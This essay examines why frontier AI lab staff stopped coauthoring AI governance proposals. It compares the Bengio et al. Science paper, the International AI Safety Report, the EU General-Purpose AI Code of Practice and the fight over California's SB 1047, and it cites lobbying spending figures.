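- **Access.** Developers would have to give outside auditors full access to their models from the start of development, so that tests for dangerous capabilities would not depend on what a company chose to report.
- **Safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aviation already uses them. Under this rule a developer would have to show that its model was safe, and a regulator would not have to prove that it was dangerous.
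- **Liability.** Developers and owners of frontier models would answer in law for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
- **Emergency powers.** For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do on their own in key social roles, and halt development or deployment if worrying abilities appeared.

All this would need much larger public bodies. The University of Oxford compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also calls for some rules to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slows, so that legislators don't have to guess the pace in advance.

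Several of these demands became stricter between versions.

| | First version, 24 October 2023 | Revised preprint, probably November 2023 | *Science*, 20 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Safety share of AI research budgets | At least a third | At least a third | At least a third |
| Burden of proof | Not addressed | Companies show that their plans keep risks acceptable | Companies make safety cases |
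| Access to models | Regulators, before deployment | Regulators, before deployment | Outside auditors, from the start of development |
| Most capable future systems | License or pause development | License development, restrict autonomy, halt development and deployment | Same as the revised preprint |

The October 2023 version already included the budget demand, liability and licensing. The revised preprint moved the burden of proof to companies, and safety cases then made that idea concrete. If the November date is right, most of the strengthening came before SB 1047 and so was not a reaction to the fight over the bill.

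Much of the list overlaps with what lab staff had helped propose in July: reporting duties, whistleblower protection, outside testing, safety standards and possibly licences. The two groups were closer on licensing than their tone suggests. Anderljung and colleagues treated it as an option for the highest-risk activities, while Bengio and colleagues reserved it for systems that did not yet exist. They differed more on safety budgets, liability and assessment. Anderljung and colleagues set no share of company budgets for safety, and liability was not among their main proposals. They also had developers assess their own models, with outside experts checking, whereas a developer required to make a safety case cannot proceed until it has done so.

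The authors included no lab staff, but they still faced the charge that licensing favours big companies. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because only developers of the largest and most capable models would carry the burden. The July authors had already given much the same answer. Russell replied that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafés and restaurants open every year. But a café does not need a billion-dollar supercomputer, and keeping one company out does more harm in a market with so few possible entrants. Bengio was more worried about a different kind of capture, in which companies influence legislation until it is too weak. Anyone who shares that worry has a good reason to write the proposal without lab staff.

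### Whether lab staff could have signed

No source reports that a lab employee was asked, so this has to be inferred. The best evidence on what lab staff thought is a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, they asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), lab respondents agreed more strongly than academics, averaging 1.54 against 1.16. Across all groups, 98 per cent agreed that labs should commission third-party audits of their models.

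TIME noted that the October paper's recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a May survey of experts, apparently this one. Many lab employees could therefore probably have accepted much of the paper's substance.

The survey is weaker evidence about whether lab staff would have signed. It was anonymous, and it asked what labs should do, not what governments should force them to do. Telling a state body before deploying a model was among the five least popular practices, averaging 0.9 across all respondents. Schuett and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups on any single practice, so the higher lab average does not show which demands lab staff would have backed.

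A lab employee would have found this paper harder to sign than the July one. Bengio and colleagues called it a consensus paper, which implies that its signatories endorsed it, whereas the July paper had disclaimed endorsement. They also compared AI companies that might neglect safety to manufacturers that dump waste in rivers to cut costs. An employee who signed would have been demanding that their own employer spend a third of its research budget on safety, a figure that journalists could check. Hadfield, until recently an adviser to OpenAI, said in the press release that the labs were spending far less on safety than on capabilities and that a third should be the minimum, which would have been harder for a current employee to say.

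Clune signed the paper while advising Google DeepMind, and Dragan's name stayed on it after the move there, so a tie to a lab did not make signing impossible. We can't tell from either case whether the company would have approved the paper for an employee who wanted to join from the start, because an adviser with a university post may not need approval and Dragan had already signed before the move. The October version would have been easier for a lab to approve, since it did not include safety cases or auditors present from the start of development. Its budget demand would probably have been the hardest part to approve.

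## The International AI Safety Report and the EU Code of Practice

When the *Science* paper came out in May 2024, its first author, Yoshua Bengio, was already leading the International AI Safety Report. Sören Mindermann, who appears to have helped run the *Science* paper, was scientific lead for the report's first two publications. Three more of the paper's coauthors, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, have been senior advisers to every edition. The paper and the report are the two best-known documents without lab coauthors, but they are not independent evidence about the labs because overlapping groups organised them.

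### How the report is made

The report began at the Bletchley Park summit, where governments agreed on 2 November 2023 to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023). A minister then told the UK Parliament that "a group of leading AI academics" would support Bengio. The government therefore had academic writers in mind before there was a draft that companies could object to.

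The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (1 February 2024) set out the rules. The chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers who guide them, and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but cannot overrule the chair. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix. The first publication has a section headed "Differing views". Staff at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and at Mila in Montréal handle the administration.

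These rules give companies no role as writers or reviewers. They came out six days before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, so their design cannot have been a response to the bill.

Companies had joined the review process by the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts, then the panel, the senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society groups read a consolidated draft.

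### Writers and reviewers in three editions

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out on 29 January 2025, and the second followed in February 2026. The figures below come from the contributor lists and exclude the chair and the scientific lead.

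| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Writers listing a university | 8 | 17 | 14 |
| Writers listing a frontier lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry reviewers | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Frontier labs among the reviewers | None | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a shorter update on technical safeguards from November 2025, has 13 writers, none of whom lists a frontier lab as an affiliation.

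The report still had no writers from the labs, but the labs' formal role in it grew. In May 2024 the secretariat thanked five British organisations and three individual researchers for comments, but no companies. Eight months later four frontier labs were reviewing drafts, and OpenAI became the fifth in 2026. This suggests that the labs were not withdrawing from outside governance work altogether, though reviewing a draft takes a company very little effort.

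It's unclear why OpenAI was missing in January 2025. AI Forum New Zealand, one of the civil society reviewers, wrote that it was one of only 80 organisations invited to contribute. The report names 33 reviewing organisations, so OpenAI may not have accepted an invitation, or it may not have received one.

Only 14 of the report's 33 writers in 2026 listed a university, fewer than its academic reputation suggests. Some of the others worked at public research institutes such as Inria in France, but many came from think tanks and non-profits, including GovAI, Demos and Epoch AI. Bengio was evidently willing to appoint people without academic posts, so a preference for professors cannot fully explain why nobody from a lab is on the list.

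Former lab staff could help write the report. Girish Sastry, formerly of OpenAI, worked on both full editions as an "Independent". The lists for 2024 and 2025 include Pascale Fung as a senior adviser, with a note that Fung gave the advice before taking up a role at Meta. The note may mean the organisers thought a job at a lab was incompatible with advising them, or it may just be careful record-keeping, since Paul Christiano has the same kind of note for a move to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

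Current lab staff appear less prominently, among the roughly 70 "informal reviewers" thanked in the 2026 edition. They include Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google, though the list does not give employers. It also includes Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone, three of the six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Miles Brundage, one of its OpenAI coauthors. People from the 2023 network were still contributing to work on the same subjects, but by commenting on drafts.

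### Independence without a written ban

The February 2024 rules don't bar company employees from writing the reports. The chair must choose writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", and the reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. Under these rules, Bengio could have appointed someone from Anthropic. The rules cover only the first two publications, so they don't settle what applied in 2026, but the outcome was the same that year.

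Governments choose the members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, and the rules do not bar them from choosing company staff. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony for both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Sony is not a frontier lab, but a government could have nominated someone from one.

In both editions, Bengio wrote that it had been important for the UK government to agree that the scientists should have "complete independence". The remark is chiefly about the government that commissioned the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, was also concerned with institutional pressure and warned that putting the report under the same organisation as a broader UN assessment could compromise the report's speed, focus and independence.

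The UK government made a stronger claim about companies after publication. Its page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that the writers included "valuable input" from industry leaders and civil society where needed. The two statements can't both be literally true. I think Bengio's foreword is more accurate. It says that reviewers from industry and civil society made the report more comprehensive and that the writers kept control of it.

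The contributor lists also disclose little about writers' interests. They give each writer's affiliation but not shareholdings, research funding or past employers, so Sastry is listed as "Independent" with no mention of having worked at OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critique of a separate UN body, notes that the European Medicines Agency publishes searchable disclosure forms for individual members, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee review confidential ones. The safety report's secretariat may have collected declarations without publishing them.

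### A summary is not a proposal

The rules also forbid policy recommendations, so the report is an evidence synthesis. It therefore differs from *Frontier AI Regulation* in both year and type of document. A fair comparison would need either a synthesis from 2023 or earlier with lab staff among its writers, or a later proposal that lab staff were free to join.

A synthesis can still affect policy through what it covers. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For 2026, Bengio narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, after what the foreword calls "extensive consultation". The report no longer addresses those four subjects. His reasons were that rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN's panel. The omission of copyright suits companies that face lawsuits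 over their training data, but there is no evidence that any of them asked for it.

Labs also influence the report by deciding what evidence to release, and keeping their staff out of the writing team does not change this. After the writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, but before it was published, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a two-page note on what the results might mean for the pace of progress and for risk, acknowledging that there was no public information about o3's real-world capabilities. OpenAI did not review that edition, but it affected the opening pages more visibly than any company that did. In 2026 the report's summary of AI-assisted cyberattacks likewise drew on security analyses by AI companies.

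### How the EU kept lab staff from drafting its Code

Unlike the UK, the European Union put the exclusion in writing. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

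On 30 July 2024, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, invited people to take part. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set three criteria for the chairs and vice-chairs who would draft the text: expertise, ability to do the job, and independence. The work was unpaid, and candidates had to be academics or other independent experts. They could have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the Code.

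Thirteen experts led the drafting of the code. The European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the office selected chairs for independence, "including absence of financial interests". An OpenAI or Google DeepMind employee would fail this test even without owning shares, because a salary is a financial interest.

Companies took part as commenters, with better access than most. The plenary had nearly 1,000 participants at its first meeting on 30 September 2024. Everyone in it could speak in working groups and had two weeks to send written comments. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs before each new draft. The first was on 23 October, and the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified it by saying that the Code was mainly for providers. The AI Office promised minutes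 to all participants.

The chairs' second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and their third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text had been due in the spring. It appeared on 10 July, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). By the Commission's count, the process had by then involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

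Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, which gives them more predictability and less paperwork. The legal duties and the fines the Commission could impose from 2 August 2026 come from the Act, and they also apply to companies that didn't sign.

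Four labs have publicly committed to following the Code, although their staff could not write it. Their employees coauthored *Frontier AI Regulation*, but this did not commit the companies to anything. Anyone judging by author lists would wrongly conclude that the labs were more involved in governance through the paper than through the Code.

### Complaints about privileged access

Critics thought the labs had far too much influence on the Code, even though no lab was among the drafters. In March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "grave concern". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they argued that the drafts weakened the Act's rules for the riskiest models and narrowed a law that legislators had already agreed on.

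On 30 April, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes one of the lobbying papers, a confidential document in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

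The unequal access is not in dispute, since the Commission had advertised the provider workshops from the start. It is harder to establish whether that access changed the text. Meta's paper shows what one company wanted, and Meta objected to the final Code and refused to sign it. The chairs also heard from hundreds of other participants, and they could have softened a passage because a company's technical argument convinced them, which would be a legitimate result of consultation.

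Two later complaints concern parts of the process that the independence test didn't cover. On 4 June the same campaign groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The call required chairs and vice-chairs to be free of outside interests but set no such test for contractors. It described contractors' work as logistical and administrative, but gave "consolidating inputs" as an example, and whoever condenses 1,600 submissions has some influence over what the chairs notice.

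The other complaint was about timing. On 30 June, ten days before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access late in the process. If they were right, this was worse than the workshops, because other participants could respond to a company's comments on the second draft when they saw the third, but had no further round in which to respond to a late change.

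### Absence by rule and withdrawal

A lab withdraws from coauthorship if its staff could have joined a paper and chose not to, or if the company stopped them. The EU Code cannot be evidence of withdrawal because no lab employee was eligible to draft it. The list of chairs would look the same whether the labs were eager or hostile.

The International AI Safety Report is a less clear-cut case, because its rules did not bar lab employees from writing it. But the government promised that academics would write it, Bengio picked the team as chair, and there is no record of him inviting a lab employee who then declined. The simplest explanation is that the organisers did not want lab staff as writers. I think that is much more likely than the labs having become less willing to coauthor, particularly since they were willing to review the report.

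Deliberate exclusion explains the lack of lab coauthors only on documents whose organisers wanted visible independence. Governments have reason to want it, since they will use the text to judge or regulate the companies. A think tank publishing a paper on licensing doesn't have to show such independence, and GovAI was willing to write with OpenAI in 2023. If lab names also became rarer on such papers, deliberate exclusion would not explain it.

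Excluding company staff from the safety report may also hide a company's growing reluctance to let them sign governance proposals, because nobody would ask the company for permission.

### What a reviewer can change

A company that reviews the safety report can only try to persuade its writers, and it does this best with knowledge of its own models, which the writers may have no other way to check. They would find it hard to refuse a correction from Google DeepMind about how a Google model behaves, but much easier to dismiss a complaint that a chapter is too pessimistic.

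None of the three editions includes the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, and outsiders can't compare drafts. AI Forum New Zealand treated the text it received as confidential and set up a sub-committee to respond.

Companies had more leverage over the EU Code, because it was voluntary and would have achieved little without the main developers. The drafting plan set aside time at the closing plenary for providers to say whether they expected to use it. The chairs knew when they read Meta's objections that Meta could refuse to sign, and it eventually did. This leverage had limits, since a company that didn't sign would still have to show by other means that it complied with the Act, and the Commission could impose common rules if the Code proved inadequate. Even so, a lab commenting on the Code probably had more power over the wording than any one of the seven lab coauthors had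 over *Frontier AI Regulation*. A lab employee who disliked a passage in that paper could only argue with the 23 other coauthors or withdraw their name.

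## The dispute over California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have been mandatory, unlike the EU's Code, which companies could refuse to sign. By the time of the veto, OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, Anthropic had given it qualified approval, and dozens of lab employees had publicly disagreed with their employers. One explanation for the lack of lab coauthors is that disputes like this made companies unwilling to let their staff publish views on regulation.

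### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the $100 million floor would have been adjusted only for inflation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that only new legislation could change that floor, and called the bill's requirements "not onerous".

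The bill dealt with catastrophes, which it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also covered other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing the model and managing its risks. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents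 to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and could not have punished employees for taking concerns to that office.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. For a model that only just met the threshold, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

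Much of SB 1047 resembles *Frontier AI Regulation*, including the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Lab employees had therefore already coauthored a paper containing most of the bill's main ideas. The paper also discussed government licences, a stricter option that the bill left out.

### How Wiener amended it

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The most important changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Wiener removed a penalty for perjury, dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and changed the legal standard for developers from giving "reasonable assurance" that a model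 was safe to taking "reasonable care".

Anthropic (2024) had requested several of these changes on 23 July in a seven-page letter to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks. The company headed the letter "Support if Amended" but wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood. Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, argued that the state should not prescribe safety practices because nobody yet knew which were best. He wanted the state instead to require companies to publish a plan and be honest about it, and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

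| Anthropic's request, 23 July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Drop the Frontier Model Division | Dropped, but a new Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the thresholds |
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Added |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Removed |
| Before any harm occurs, enforce only against missing or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Narrowed, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop other violations |
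| Remove identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees | Contractors and unpaid advisers still protected |

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, complained to the Los Angeles Times that the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities or open-source developers. Both men thought a lab had changed the bill, but no one can show that the lab coauthors of 2023 had a similar influence.

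The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, and the bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

### What the companies said

OpenAI and Anthropic both stated their final positions on 21 August. In a letter to Wiener marked "OPPOSE", OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave three main reasons. He argued first that biological, nuclear and similar threats are matters of national security, and that the expertise to handle them is in federal agencies, so states would be competing to hire scarce specialists away from those agencies. Second, a patchwork of state laws would, in his view, slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. Third, he warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

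Kwon listed federal measures that OpenAI did support, including President Biden's order on AI and a Senate bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. He thought states could still regulate narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. His description of the letter is nearly right. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a new state board, but did not dispute the threshold, the testing, the audits or the deadlines. The letter's arguments would have applied almost equally well to any other state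 bill on frontier models.

Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, criticised the company's opposition two days later in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). OpenAI was easy to criticise because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a federal licensing agency in May 2023. Opposing a state bill did not strictly contradict that request, but SB 1047 did not even require licences, and there was no sign of a federal law.

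Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom instead. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, judged that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. He thought companies like his could manage the burden, and he particularly liked the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, since nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about them. His remaining concerns were mostly the requests in the table that Wiener had refused or only partly met, and the new audit rules, which he found ambiguous.

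Journalists described this position in conflicting ways. Silicon Republic listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents the day after the letter. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described the company as cautiously supporting it, while Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that it had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Brice's account is closest to the letter's text, since Amodei judged the bill favourably but never asked Newsom to sign it. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed a successor bill, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

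Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times' editorial board that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but worried about open-source models, which outsiders can download and modify. Meta releases such models, so a duty to prevent harm from altered copies would matter more to it than to OpenAI. McKinley also called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", which may be why Meta did not offer the board a list of amendments like Anthropic's when they met.

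### Employees who backed the bill

On 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom, current and former lab employees published a statement asking for it to become law. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them and add safeguards. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported around 120 signatories, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113.

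Of the signatories, 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill, about a third of the 113 counted. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, listed 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former employees, such as Kokotajlo and Saunders, and staff of companies that had not opposed the bill, such as Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. Some people signed anonymously.

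The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, later advertised the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). That is misleading because many of the signatories had already left those companies.

The same press release offers journalists an interview with Cullen O'Keefe, "formerly Policy Frontiers Research Lead at OpenAI". O'Keefe was one of the four OpenAI coauthors of *Frontier AI Regulation* and one of its three main contributors. In July 2023 O'Keefe argued for regulation while working at OpenAI, but no longer worked there when available to argue for a specific bill fourteen months later. The release doesn't include the date of O'Keefe's departure or the reason for it, so it isn't evidence that the departure was related to the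 bill.

### Academics on both sides

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had coauthored the *Science* paper, campaigned for the bill. On 7 August Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence or prior permission, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable (responsible even if they had taken every reasonable precaution). The large developers had already promised to do many of the things it required. In *Science* less than three months earlier, Bengio, Hinton and Russell had asked for considerably more.

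The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers in favour, but academics were also prominent among its opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, argued in Fortune that the bill would harm American innovation. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against it. The trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups cited the academic opposition in a joint letter asking for a veto.

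NetChoice and its allies mainly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Jeremy Howard had made the same objection to *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023, and he also opposed SB 1047. The arguments had hardly changed since then, but the companies now had to take a position on the bill.

Ties to industry did not predict which side an academic took. Hinton and Li had both worked at Google, but they disagreed over the bill. Li was also running a start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Brice.

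In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, and he wanted rules that considered where a system was used. OpenAI had argued differently, with Kwon wanting to leave the work of reducing AI's risks to the federal government. Wiener called the veto a setback but was glad that Newsom at least agreed California had a role in that work. Newsom then asked Li to help lead a group that would propose new safeguards.

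### Whether the bill made coauthorship harder

When lab employees coauthored governance proposals in July 2023, they had no bill to judge. A bill settles details such as who carries out an audit, and companies state their positions on it in writing. An employee's later paper on the same details looks like lobbying if it agrees with the company, and the bill's supporters can quote it if it disagrees. A manager who would have approved the paper in 2023 therefore has good reason to hold it back until after the vote.

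This is a plausible account of how pending legislation discourages coauthorship, but there is no direct evidence that SB 1047 stopped anyone from coauthoring a governance proposal. There is no record of an author withdrawing, a company refusing permission because of the bill, or an organiser trying and failing to recruit lab staff.

The company letters also suggest that fewer papers would have caused a conflict than the argument implies. An OpenAI employee could have written in September 2024 that the federal government should license frontier models without contradicting Kwon's letter. Even *Frontier AI Regulation* would not have conflicted with it, because the paper took no position on which agency should be in charge. A paper arguing that states should act because Congress had not would have been awkward for OpenAI.

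Anthropic was friendlier to the bill, but its employees had more ways to contradict the company because Dempsey and Amodei had taken positions in its letters on incident deadlines, customer checks, contractors, audits and enforcement before harm. A paper by Anthropic staff recommending a 72-hour deadline would have clashed with the July letter, though the company might not have minded much. So a company's support for a bill doesn't necessarily make it easier for its employees to publish on the subject.

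The employee statement is the best evidence on whether lab staff would openly contradict their employers, and 37 did. At OpenAI, 15 people signed within three weeks of Kwon's letter. This counts against the idea that the dispute frightened lab staff into silence. The statement is weaker evidence about coauthorship, because a paper usually needs the company's approval, unlike a personal signature. Companies could therefore have become stricter about papers while tolerating, or being unable to prevent, personal signatures.

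If the labs' opposition to the bill had reduced coauthorship, it should have fallen more at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta than at Anthropic. The *Science* paper and the International AI Safety Report show no such difference, but they are a weak test because their organisers probably did not want staff from any lab. Papers from think tanks that were still willing to write with the labs would be a better test.

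The bill may also have made academics less willing to write with lab staff. In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and Russell told Californian officials that companies' voluntary promises were not enough, while OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the same officials to reject the bill. An academic who invited an OpenAI employee to coauthor a policy paper that autumn would have had to explain why. There is no evidence, however, that any academic considered such an invitation and decided against it.

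SB 1047 came too late to be a factor in documents begun in 2023, including the *Science* paper. An earlier proposal by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 294, is a possible exception. TIME reported on it on 13 September 2023, nearly six weeks before the first version of that paper. It already contained safety testing, disclosure, liability and customer checks by cloud providers. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, explains that SB 294 was an "intent bill", which states what legislators hope to do and could not become law at that stage of the year. Wiener said he had consulted experts in industry and academia and would spend the autumn collecting comments. A cautious company might have begun watching what its employees published as soon as it read this, but it had no detailed text to oppose, and work on the *Science* paper was already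 under way by mid-September.

SB 1047 could therefore have discouraged lab staff from coauthoring papers, but only from February 2024 onwards. Any such effect could have outlasted the veto, because Wiener introduced a new bill the following year, and anything a lab employee had published in the meantime about audits or incident reports could have come up in the debate over it.

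## Lobbying and policy papers issued in the companies' own names

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied directly on SB 1047, each writing to Californian officials to say what it wanted done with the bill. Such lobbying may have replaced coauthorship. In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly anyone in Washington, and a widely read paper was an easy way to reach legislators. By 2026 both had teams of lobbyists and published proposals under their own names, so perhaps they no longer needed academics to promote their ideas. If so, lobbying should have grown as coauthorship fell, and the companies should have used both for much the same purposes.

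### Federal lobbying since 2023

US law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | $3.1 million |
| January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |

*OpenAI ups its lobbying efforts nearly seven-fold* (2025) gives OpenAI's totals for 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's 2025 total combines three quarterly figures from the website Ithildin with the $890,000 the company reported for the last quarter on its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026). Anthropic's first two figures come from TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and the third comes from Quartz (2026). For 2026, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary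 of a Financial Times report, gives half-year totals for both companies. Anthropic's total equals the $1.56 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the first quarter plus the $1.97 million that Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives for the second.

Both companies' spending grew about elevenfold in two years, but neither spends as much as the established technology firms. In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the first half of 2026 Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly in line with earlier years. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts its third-quarter spending at $5.9 million.

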